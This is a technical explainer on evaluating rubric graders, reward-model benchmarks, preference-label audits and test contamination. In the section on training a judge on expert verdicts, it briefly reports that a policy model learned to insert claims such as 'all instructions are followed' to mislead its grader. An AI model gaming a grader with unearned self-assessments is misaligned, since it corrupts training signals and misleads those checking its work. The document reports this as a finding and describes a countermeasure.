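Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen-3-32B look similar when grading criteria that an answer meets, but Qwen-3-32B scores only half as well on violated criteria. Even people score much lower on violated criteria than on met ones.

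Suppose an answer meets 75 of 100 criteria and violates the other 25. A grader that finds 15 of the violations, misses 10, and wrongly fails 5 of the met criteria has an F1 of 0.90 on met criteria and 0.67 on violated ones, close to Gemini-3-Pro's scores. It judges 85% of the criteria correctly but misses 40% of the violations. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same F1 scores, so testers should also report recall on violations.

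If the grader misses a violation, the worse answer can tie with the better one. In the shopping-list pair, answer B's only fault is the walnuts, so a grader that overlooks them will mark B as meeting all five criteria, the same as A. This can happen with any IF-RewardBench pair, because violations in the worse answer are the only evidence for the preference.

False alarms often do less damage than missed violations. If the grader reads "numbered list" too strictly, it may fail both answers on c3, and the errors cancel out when the answers are compared. A false alarm on only the better answer can still hide or reverse the preference. But under all-or-nothing scoring, a single missed violation can pass an answer that should fail, and training would then reward the policy model for the fault.

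To estimate a grader's recall to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs around 100 real violations. If answers violate a quarter of their criteria, people need to grade about 400 criteria to find that many.

### The hardest constraints to check

On IF-RewardBench, judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on situation and style constraints, such as playing a role or keeping a tone. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict may not suit these last two categories. Judges also had more trouble checking constraints in a chain or a selection than single constraints or simple combinations.

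Pan and colleagues divided RubricEval's criteria into 13 types and found that most judges had trouble with five of them:

- staying on a topic
- following a format or template
- meeting a general standard of quality
- completing the task
- keeping to a role

Role-play is therefore difficult in both benchmarks, but their results on format seem to conflict. This is probably because RubricEval discarded every criterion on which its first four judges agreed, which would have removed most of the simple format checks. The remaining format criteria include whether a text has the format of a travelogue video script.

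RubricEval also found chains and selections difficult. Nine of the twelve judges tested on the Hard subset had their lowest average F1 on these instructions, although this part of the subset has only 110 items.

Judges also have different weaknesses. On criteria about the order of items, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o only 61.3%. A tester whose instructions often ask for sorted lists would learn little from either judge's overall score.

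### Four ways to misapply a correct rubric

Judges still made mistakes on RubricBench when they had the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues examined these mistakes and describe four patterns.

A judge can wrongly treat a requirement as optional. For example, a user needs a complete replacement for a function in a program that places planets. Answer A supplies the whole function, while answer B supplies only a patch. The judge notes that B fails the requirement but chooses it anyway because its explanation is better.

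A judge can change the weights of a rubric's criteria when it compares answers. In one example, the rubric requires both a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. One answer is a screenplay about an invented player. The other uses a real player's name, but in a college setting and without the screenplay format. The judge finds that both fail the NFL requirement, then counts the criteria each answer meets and picks the screenplay because it meets four out of five.

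A judge may invent a tie-breaker when the rubric has no rule for ties. For example, two answers about hydration meet every criterion, and the judge prefers one because it fits better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric does not mention.

The judge does not reject both answers to the SQL-to-MongoDB request, although neither does the job. One answer's code does not compile. The other's compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be. The judge chooses the second because it compiles.

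In all four cases, the judge both checked the criteria and decided the winner. Testers can prevent most of these mistakes by having the judge return only a verdict on each criterion and using code to apply the weights, must-haves and tie rule. If both NFL requirements were must-haves, for example, both answers would score zero and neither would win. But code can't correct a wrong verdict on a single criterion.

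### Training a judge on expert verdicts

If a general model grades poorly, developers can train it on human verdicts. He and colleagues did this for AdvancedIF, starting from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Annotators marked every criterion in each rubric yes or no and justified each verdict. In one example, the user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, each under a header in bold, italics and underline. The annotator accepts the eight hikes but fails the headers, which are only bold.

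In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the annotators' verdicts and justifications on about 5,000 prompts. In the second, it wrote its own justifications on about 14,000 prompts and received a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. F1 against human verdicts on a held-out set rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. The general model o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

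The trained judge had an advantage because the held-out answers came from the same annotation project as its training data. The result for o3-mini also matters because He and colleagues use that model to grade the AdvancedIF benchmark. Under the benchmark's all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole prompt.

Answers can also contain text that may sway the grader. During training, the policy model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed", and the untrained judge was more easily misled. He and colleagues added to every rubric a criterion that the answer contain no such self-evaluation.

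IF-CRITIC relies on model-written verdicts instead. DeepSeek-R1 graded 110,000 answers, two other models checked its explanations, and majority voting selected the final verdicts. In a manual check of 353 of these verdicts, 96.0% were correct. Wen and colleagues first trained the critic by imitation, then on pairs of gradings that differed only where one had a wrong verdict, to concentrate training on those criteria. The critic grades a whole rubric in one call, with an explanation for each criterion, and it outperformed o4-mini and Gemini-3-Pro on four benchmarks. This is further evidence that a separate call for each criterion is not always necessary.

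### Small and cheap graders

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They graded one criterion at a time and obtained the verdict in three ways.

The first was to have the model write "Yes" or "No". The second was to compare the probabilities it gave to the two words:

margin = log(probability of "Yes") − log(probability of "No")

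The function σ from the Bradley-Terry model turns this margin into a score between 0 and 1. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the margin is log 3, or 1.10, and the score is 0.75.

The third method was to attach a probe, a simple classifier that uses the language model's internal state after the model has processed the answer and the criterion. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

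The paper uses two test sets. The first, PointRubric, has 4,168 answers to 1,042 general requests, with six criteria for each request. Its accuracy score gives essential criteria three times the weight of the others. The second set covers science questions, and its score is the average of the F1 scores for met and violated criteria.

| Model and method | PointRubric accuracy (%) | Science, average F1 |
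|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, written verdict | 51.8 | 0.443 |
| 1.7B, Yes/No probabilities | 76.6 | 0.449 |
| 1.7B, probe | 87.5 | 0.835 |
| 8B, written verdict | 88.8 | 0.609 |
| 8B, Yes/No probabilities | 90.7 | 0.756 |
| 8B, probe | 91.4 | 0.864 |

A small model's internal state therefore contains more information about compliance than its written verdicts do. But the comparison is uneven because the probe, unlike the other methods in the table, was trained on labelled examples. After fine-tuning on such examples, the 1.7B model's written verdicts reached 90.2% on PointRubric, better than the probe. On the science questions they reached only 0.708, so training explains much of the probe's advantage but not all of it.

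The reward version of the probe needed only 500 labelled answers, which cost about $2.43. In a training run, it took less than a tenth of the judging time of an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts.

Its main weakness is that GPT-4o supplied all the labels. When members of the research team graded 100 PointRubric answers by hand, GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 90.9% of the time with the same weighting. But the set contains many easy cases. According to GPT-4o, about 40% of its answers meet every criterion, and another 28% score 3 or less out of 10. On RubricEval's Hard subset, GPT-4o scored only 56%. A probe trained on GPT-4o's labels will probably repeat its mistakes. The 1.7B probe's score on the science questions also fell to 0.741 when the test included answers from two new models.

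Decision models are another cheap option. For 5,003 criterion checks, Rao and Callison-Burch paid about 6 cents for Jev, a decision model, and about $1.80 to $20 for each LLM judge. Jev matched the human labels on 81.0% of the yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and 77.1% of those for health advice, while the LLM judges ranged from 70% to 80%.

A tester could let such a model grade every criterion and send only its least confident verdicts to an LLM judge. This saved money in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests but barely improved accuracy. Even with the best possible confidence cut-off, the combination was at most 2.7 points better than the best single judge, because the LLM judges tended to repeat the cheap model's mistakes. Cheap graders are therefore good enough for filtering or a first pass, but people should still check the verdicts that set a benchmark's labels.

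## Turning grades into preference labels and auditing existing preference data

A tester who has graded several answers to one instruction can turn the grades into preference pairs for testing a reward model. Choosing the better answer is easy when one meets every criterion, but harder when each fails a different one.

### Ranking five shopping lists

Suppose the policy model has written five shopping lists. A and C are the answers from earlier sections, and E, F and G are new. In the table, 1 means the answer meets the criterion.

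| Answer | Fault | c1 (80 words) | c2 (vegetarian) | c3 (numbered) | c4 (six items) | c5 (no nuts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Seven items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E | Ham | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| F | Ham, seven items | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| G | Too long, walnuts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Wen and colleagues' rule that the better answer must meet every criterion the other meets, and at least one more, is called Pareto dominance. If g(X, k) is the grade of answer X on criterion k, then X dominates Y when both of these hold:

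g(X, k) ≥ g(Y, k) for every criterion k

g(X, k) > g(Y, k) for at least one criterion k

The preprint by Wen and colleagues misprints the first condition, so that it compares the better answer's grade with itself and is always true. Anyone who coded the formula as printed would find that C dominates E (on c2) and that E also dominates C (on c4). The version published in July 2026 has the correct formula.

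The five answers form ten pairs, and dominance determines the preference in six of them. A beats each of the other four answers, and C and E both beat F. The remaining four pairs are undecided.

| Pair | First answer wins on | Second answer wins on | Verdict by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and E | c2 | c4 | Tie |
| C and G | c1, c5 | c4 | C |
| E and G | c1, c5 | c2 | E |
| F and G | c1, c5 | c2, c4 | Tie |

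An average score would have ordered two of the four, but only by weighting all five criteria equally. If the vegetarian diet mattered more than the word limit and the nuts together, G would be better than E.

### What the undecided pairs would have tested

Wen and colleagues drop undecided pairs. The remaining labels are correct whatever positive weights the criteria have, so nobody has to agree on how bad including ham is compared with including a seventh item.

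The drawback is that the test contains no trade-offs, so it can't show whether a reward model penalises ham more than a seventh item, even though reward models have to score such pairs all the time during training.

Dominance decides fewer pairs as rubrics get longer. If each answer had an independent 75% chance of meeting each criterion, dominance would decide about 52% of pairs with five criteria, 23% with ten, and 3% with twenty. Real failures aren't independent, so the true figures will differ, but a tester with rubrics as long as those in ComplexConstraints (10 to 40 criteria) should expect to lose most pairs.

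A tester can instead keep a pair if the two rubric scores are far enough apart. *Rubricon* requires a difference of more than 0.10 when it compares rubric scores with the human preferences in RubricBench. Between 1,576 and 2,133 of 3,441 comparisons met that threshold, depending on the method used to write the rubrics. For the shopping lists, the same threshold would order eight of the ten pairs and drop only the two ties. This keeps some pairs with trade-offs in the test, but the accuracy of their labels depends on the weights. A tester who uses a threshold should report accuracy separately for pairs that dominance also decides.

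### Eight answers from one model

Wen and colleagues had one model write all eight answers to an instruction to keep them similar in style and writing quality. If GPT-5 had written one answer and a small open model the other, a reward model could have picked the right one by its better prose. This setup also resembles how developers use reward models, since best-of-N and RLHF both compare answers from one policy model.

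For instructions without grading scripts, the two independent graders came from a team of 22 annotators who held or were studying for university degrees and had passed a test. A third person settled their disagreements and checked about a third of the other answers.

The first two graders gave the same verdict 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

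kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most answers meet most criteria, so two careless graders who usually said "yes" would often agree by chance. In a later round, annotators rechecked all the verdicts and agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

The rise from 0.67 to 0.87 overstates the improvement. The first figure compares two people working separately, while the second compares annotators with final verdicts that their own corrections helped set. The published numbers also imply chance agreement of about 76% in the first case and 62% in the second, probably because the team took the first measurement before dropping the instructions that every answer followed. The 0.67 figure better reflects how well two people agree on these criteria unaided.

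After a final check by two reviewers, 9,145 (71.2%) of the preferences that the dominance rule had produced remained. Each instruction has an average of 10.9 preferences out of 28 possible pairs.

The reviewers looked for two problems in particular. The first was pairs where both answers break the same constraint but the supposedly worse answer breaks it less. Suppose one list has 300 words and no nuts, and another has 85 words and a few walnuts. Both fail c1, so dominance ranks the 300-word list higher, but not every user would prefer it.

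IF-RewardBench also removed pairs whose answers differ greatly in style, format or writing quality, or in which the worse answer is stronger in these respects. Removing them makes the labels safer, but it also removes cases like answer B, the charming list with walnuts. A reward model that overrates charming answers could therefore score higher on IF-RewardBench than it should. LLMBar's adversarial pairs test that weakness directly, so it makes sense to use both benchmarks.

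A reward model that always chose the longer answer would do no better than guessing, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 49% of pairs. The preferred answers average 1,276 characters and the others 1,248.

### One compliant answer against three

RewardBench 2 has a smaller and simpler test of the same ability, called Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF). Malik and colleagues took 160 unreleased prompts from real users and added one constraint to each, such as "Answer without the letter u". Five strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the answers, and code checked them. Each test item has one answer that meets the constraint and three that don't. The reward model must give the compliant answer the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

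In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with the added constraint that every sentence end with an emoji. All the answers give much the same explanation from the Greek, so they differ mainly in their use of emojis.

With a single criterion, an answer that passes always dominates one that fails. But Malik and colleagues point out that the answer must also respond to the original question, and that it isn't clear whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. Answer quality is in effect a second criterion that the code doesn't check. They dealt with this in three ways:

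- They took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that quality would be similar.
- They removed the constraints that damaged answers most, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.
- They checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the compliant answer worse in other respects.

They also removed constraints that made no sense for a prompt, such as a rule about variable names in a question unrelated to code.

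| | IF-RewardBench | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 842 | 160 |
| Answers per instruction | 8 written, 7.1 kept on average | 4 |
| Preferences | 9,145 | 480 |
| Graded criteria per instruction | 5.4 on average | 1 |
| Graders | People, with scripts for some instructions | Code, with a manual quality check |
| Multi-turn and system-prompt instructions | Yes | No |

Precise IF has more certain labels because its constraints can be checked with code, which rarely gives a wrong result. IF-RewardBench covers much more of what users ask for, including constraints on tone and role, but its labels depend on human judgement. A reward model that does well only on Precise IF may have learned to spot formatting tricks.

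### Auditing labels that someone else collected

Developers often train or test reward models on preference data from elsewhere, in which annotators chose the answer they thought better overall. The dominance rule can show how well those labels reflect instruction following. An audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs and hide the labels from everyone involved in grading.
2. Write a rubric for each instruction without looking at the answers.
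3. Grade both answers on every criterion.
4. Compare the grades with the label. The pair is supported if the labelled winner dominates, contradicted if the labelled loser dominates, and undecided if neither does.
5. Have people recheck every contradicted pair and a random sample of the supported ones.

Rubrics used to audit preference labels must not depend on those labels. *OpenRubrics* (Liu et al.) discards rubrics that disagree with the label, but in an audit this filter would remove the contradictions the audit is meant to find.

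Auditors should also save the individual grades so that others can rederive the verdicts. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for safety data, using eight fixed rules to turn recorded attributes of prompts and answers into preferences. Rerunning the rules on the stored attributes reproduced all 465 labels and the decisions to exclude the other pairs. A wrong grade will produce the same wrong label every time, so, as the paper notes, reproducing the labels doesn't establish that they or the attributes agree with human judgement.

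Suppose an audit of 1,000 invented pairs gives these results:

| Result | Pairs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 516 | The labelled winner dominates |
| Contradicted | 84 | The labelled loser dominates |
| Undecided, equal grades | 250 | Both answers meet the same criteria |
| Undecided, mixed grades | 150 | Each answer wins on at least one criterion |

The contradiction rate is 8.4% of all pairs but 14% of the 600 that the grades decide, so a report should state the denominator. In the 250 pairs with equal grades, the annotators must have chosen on some other basis, so these pairs aren't errors. But if most pairs in a dataset have equal grades, a reward model trained on it will learn little about following instructions.

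Some of the 84 contradictions will be the grader's fault. Imagine that a perfect grader would have found 60 contradictions among the 600 decided pairs, and that the real grader reverses the order in 5% of pairs. It finds 57 of the 60 real contradictions. It also reverses 27 of the 540 pairs whose labels were fine, which brings the total to 84. A fairly accurate grader would therefore be wrong about almost a third of the contradictions it reported, because sound labels greatly outnumber bad ones. (The example leaves out errors that move pairs into or out of the undecided rows.)

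An error rate near 5% is plausible. Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades by hand on 50 pairs, and the grades led to the same preference as their own in 96.0% of them. With so few pairs, the true error rate could be below 1% or above 10%.

### What a contradiction can mean

Once people have rechecked the contradicted pairs, each contradiction should have one of three explanations: a wrong label, a quality the rubric doesn't cover, or a grading error.

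*RE-PO* (2025) includes an apparently wrong label from a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The task is to classify a text by topic. The rejected answer gives the correct category number and briefly explains that the text is about a film. The preferred answer starts with the same number but adds a long series of unrequested problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The paper's training method estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct. Grading the answers with a rubric that requires classifying only the given text would also contradict the label.

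In other cases, the annotator had a good reason that the rubric doesn't cover. They might prefer an answer that exceeds a word limit by three words because it corrects a factual error that the other answer repeats. The label is reasonable as a judgement of overall quality but wrong as a judgement of instruction following. An auditor shouldn't count it as noise, but shouldn't use the pair to test instruction following either.

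Grading errors are most likely on subjective criteria. Xie and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4o more about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity than about facts or explicit constraints. If most contradictions involve criteria like these, the auditor should suspect the grader first.

Supported pairs deserve some suspicion too, because a judge can choose the right answer for a poor reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators on pairs from HelpSteer3, a large human-labelled dataset. When the models chose the answer the human label favoured, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed 26.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 33.6% of the time. In one example about messages to a friend who has lost their job, the judge prefers a message for its upbeat energy,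 but the human critic objects that it dismisses the friend's feelings. The percentages are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided whether each critique, including its own, matched the human one.

Written reasons help explain contradictions. HelpSteer3's annotators justified each choice in 10 to 50 words, so an auditor can often tell whether an annotator overlooked a constraint or noticed it but cared more about something else.

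### Disagreement rates in real datasets

Several research teams have compared the labels in public datasets with the output of an automatic checker. None of them used the dominance rule with verified grades, so the disagreement rates they report don't measure how often the labels contradict the instructions.

Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge HelpSteer3 pairs using rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. Its judgments differed from the labels on 28.6% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for an LLM judge without a rubric.

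In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check the preference labels in five open datasets. The model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It agreed more often on the fifth, a code dataset, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to notice.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges general rubrics meant to apply to any prompt. The judges matched an average of 65.0% of the human labels across four datasets, including HelpSteer3. Keeping only the criteria that tended to favour the preferred answers raised the average to 68.6%.

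*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, two older datasets.

| Dataset | Checker | Labels disputed |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | LLM judge with generated rubrics | 28.6% |
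| HelpSteer3 | LLM judge without a rubric | 29.7% |
| HelpSteer | Reward model | 20% to 30% |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reward model | 20% to 30% |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39.0% |
| SHP | Cleanlab | 47.8% |

The share of labels disputed in a single dataset can vary at least threefold depending on the checker, so none of these figures is a reliable error rate. A judge that is right 75% of the time would dispute a quarter of the labels in a dataset with no labeling errors. The Cleanlab figures have a different weakness because they come from checking each answer separately, not against the answer it was paired with. In HH-RLHF and SHP, "preferred" means only better than one other answer, which may be impossible to tell from the answer alone. A rate close to 50% may mean that the checker was nearly guessing.

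The evidence shows only that ordinary LLM judges dispute nearly 30% of HelpSteer3's labels. Someone would need to check a sample by hand to estimate how many of those labels are wrong, or wrong about instruction following.

### When annotators disagree with each other

Part of the disagreement in these datasets existed before anyone chose the final label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual choices behind two human-labelled datasets, including some left out of the published versions. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Agreement (kappa) was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

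Three of the researchers then classified the causes in 50 such pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are matters of taste that no constraint settles. For example, one user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and gets two answers, one 356 words long and the other 53. If the user set no length limit, both answers would get the same grades under a rubric, and the pair would count as undecided in the audit. That is the right result, because the label records one group's taste rather than compliance.

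Published agreement figures can hide this. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings of each answer and kept the three that agreed most, which raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but they also kept the three closest annotations and excluded pairs on which even those three differed widely. That kappa measures agreement only among the remaining annotations, so two annotators who saw a new pair might not agree that well.

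More annotators won't remove every error either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent annotators tend to err in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The effect may be smaller for instruction following, since judging harm depends more on values than checking a word count does, but judgements of tone and style could also be affected.

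Relabelling contradicted pairs is better than simply deleting them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, reports that the discarded pairs were not all incorrect or useless, and that relabelling them improved its reward models. The team also got unsatisfactory results from fully automatic cleaning. For a test of instruction following, the best approach is to have human reviewers relabel contradicted pairs against the rubric, keep the original label alongside the new one, and leave out any pair they can't agree on.

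## Keeping the test independent of training data and tested models

In October 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers told the company that about 5,000 prompts in the model's training data seemed to overlap with prompts in the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the overlap and the effect of removing it. Such overlap, called contamination, matters because a high score may then reflect memory instead of judgement.

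### How benchmark prompts reached the training data

Skywork trained its models on about 82,000 preference pairs, 73% of them from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. Magpie's developers give a chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model makes up a request and answers it. The overlap occurred in Magpie Ultra, which was generated with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

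The cause is uncertain, partly because the prompts had already been reused across datasets. RewardBench takes items from LLMBar and other sources, and some of those prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training dataset. Test prompts could therefore have ended up in Skywork without anyone copying the benchmark.

The Skywork team measured the overlap with a script from the maintainers. It searches for runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words (n-grams) that occur in both the training data and the benchmark.

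| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork v0.1 (original) | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork v0.2 (cleaned) | 460 | 445 |

The middle column counts test prompts that share a long run of words with at least one training prompt. The right-hand column counts training prompts that match at least one test prompt. The numbers differ because many training prompts can match the same test prompt. Skywork v0.1 had about eight matching training prompts for each affected test prompt.

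Liu and colleagues made v0.2 by removing matching pairs from Magpie Ultra only. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92% but the number of affected test prompts by only 32%. They consider the remaining overlap minor and probably harmless, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the cleaned data. Reports of overlap should include the number of test prompts with a match, because it shows how much of the test is affected.

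Many other open models on the leaderboard, including several near the top, had the same problem as Skywork because their developers trained them on Preference 700K (a mixture of eight public datasets) and Nectar.

### Why the scores rose after cleaning

The team retrained both of its models on the cleaned data, expecting lower scores if contamination had inflated the original scores. The average scores went up slightly.

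| RewardBench section | 8B, original | 8B, cleaned | 27B, original | 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs expressed different preferences from the ones RewardBench measures. They saw no obvious difference between the removed prompts and the rest, but they didn't compare the answers. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, which may have helped.

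Another explanation is that the models had seen the prompts but not the test's answers. Llama wrote new answers for Magpie Ultra, and another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked them. Having seen a request for a nut-free shopping list doesn't tell a model which of two new lists is better. Contamination is more serious when the training data also contains the test's answers, and most serious when it contains the preference labels as well.

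Some of the changes may also be due to chance. On Chat Hard, the section closest to instruction following, the 27B model lost 1.5 points and the 8B model gained 1.1. The section has 456 pairs, so those changes amount to about seven and five pairs.

Results on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with mostly new prompts, support this reading. Malik and colleagues tested both versions of the 27B model on it, and the original scored 75.8 and the cleaned version 75.3. On precise instruction following they scored 40.3 and 37.5, a difference of four or five prompts out of 160. The gain from cleaning therefore didn't carry over to the new test, and the overlap probably made little difference. However, a dataset that included RewardBench's answers and labels could have had a much larger effect.

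### Comparing prompts to find copies

The simplest check for contamination is an exact match. A program converts a test prompt and a training prompt to lower case, strips punctuation and extra spaces, and checks whether they are identical. This almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses prompts that differ by even one word.

N-gram overlap also catches partial copies. Suppose a test contains this prompt:

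"Please read the following request carefully before you answer: write a numbered shopping list of at most six items without nuts."

The prompt has 21 words, so it contains 14 runs of eight words (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on). The table compares the prompt with three invented training prompts.

| Training prompt | Shared 8-word runs | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a numbered shopping list of at most six items for a camping trip." | 3 | Yes |
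| "Give me up to half a dozen things to buy, numbered, and leave out nuts." | 0 | No |
| "Please read the following request carefully before you answer: translate this poem into French." | 2 | Yes |

The first training prompt shares ten consecutive words with the test prompt, from "write" to "items", which gives three matching runs of eight words. The check is right to flag it, because it is a partial copy. The second asks for almost the same thing in different words, and the check misses it. The third is a false alarm, because it shares only a stock opening with the test prompt. Checking for shorter runs would produce more false alarms, and checking for longer ones would miss more partial copies.

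Embedding similarity can find paraphrases. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths as vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. The tester sets a threshold and examines every pair above it.

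Embeddings are particularly weak at detecting copied instruction-following prompts, because a small change in wording can reverse which answer is better. "A shopping list with nuts" and "a shopping list without nuts" would probably have similar embeddings, although the better answer to one is the worse answer to the other. A sensible approach is to use embeddings to find possible copies and have a person decide which ones are copies.

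All of these checks need access to the training data, which many developers keep secret. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative that looks for peaks in a model's output distribution, since a model that has memorised a text tends to repeat it. That can work for an LLM judge, but a scalar reward model produces no text to examine. A tester could instead reword the test prompts without changing their meaning and see whether the model's accuracy drops.

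If the training data is public, the tester can score the model separately on matched and unmatched items. A much higher score on matched items would suggest memorisation, although those items could also be easier.

### Requiring a shared name or source

Stock phrases are a common nuisance in writing prompts, which often use the same academic expressions. Weng and colleagues designed a stricter rule in 2026 when they checked 12,999 training prompts for a policy model against five benchmarks, including IFEval. They removed a prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if it met both of these conditions:

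- It had enough n-gram overlap with a test prompt, with a limit set for each benchmark.
- The two prompts shared something specific, such as a quoted title, a named person or organisation, a source document or a long passage of reference text.

The rule removed 27 prompts (0.2%), all from a creative and general writing dataset. They matched prompts in two writing benchmarks. None of the 4,999 prompts from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, matched anything in IFEval or the other benchmarks.

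The second condition avoids false alarms like the stock opening above. But it would also keep the camping-trip prompt, a real partial copy, because "a numbered shopping list of at most six items" contains no title or name. Many instruction-following prompts use only ordinary words, so the zero for VerInstruct is weaker evidence of a clean dataset than it seems. For such prompts, a tester could treat an unusual combination of constraints as the specific element that both prompts must share.

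Weng and colleagues also chose not to remove prompts that share only a task type or template with a test. For example, about 7% of the checkable constraints in their VerInstruct prompts are word counts, which IFEval also tests. Keeping these prompts is reasonable, because a model has to learn about word limits somehow, but a dataset can then pass the check and still prepare a model for the particular constraints in a benchmark.

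### Prompts that nobody has published

Starting with unpublished prompts avoids much of this work. Malik and colleagues took most of RewardBench 2's prompts from unreleased conversations that users had agreed to share. These prompts supply the sections on factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics and focus, which contain 1,313 of the benchmark's 1,865 items, or about 70%. The 450 safety prompts come from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and the team wrote the other 102 with some help from AI models.

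Most earlier tests reused existing prompts. Malik and colleagues compare RewardBench 2 with eight earlier tests, and only one of these, the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, used unseen prompts.

They also compared their prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks for policy models and made sure that none overlapped. This check has a different purpose from Skywork's. Researchers often want to know whether a high score on a reward-model test predicts a better policy model. If the reward-model test took its prompts from IFEval and the policy model was also scored on IFEval, the two scores might rise together because of the shared prompts. Removing the overlap rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show that the prompts are absent from every reward model's training data. Using unreleased prompts protected against that, though the protection weakened once the benchmark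 became public.

New prompts can also reuse existing material. The precise instruction-following section takes its constraints from IFBench, so a developer who trains a reward model on those constraint types is training it for this section, even without using any of the section's prompts.

Using unreleased prompts barely reduces reproducibility as long as the team publishes the finished test, because anyone can rerun it. But without access to the original pool of conversations, others can't repeat the collection, check whether the team's filters favoured certain requests, or draw a second sample to see how much the scores vary.

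### Private, refreshed and dated tests

A private test set offers longer protection. The tester keeps the prompts, answers and labels private, runs other people's reward models on them, and publishes only the scores. This suits reward models with public weights, because the tester can run them without sending the test items to anyone. To test an LLM judge that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send every item to the company, which could keep them.

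If the test is private, outsiders can't rerun it or check its labels for errors like those in RubricEval. The owner may also sell data or models to the developers being ranked. If the owner publishes the rubric-writing protocol and a random sample of items, others can judge the quality of the rest. The owner can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file in advance, so that others can detect any later change to the items.

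Refreshing a test means replacing its items regularly, so that models have less time to learn them. The old items can then be published so that others can check past scores. But a new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so a rise from 70 to 75 may not mean that reward models improved. MultiChallenge already has this problem because its items and judge have changed. Running a few older reward models on every edition gives a common point of comparison.

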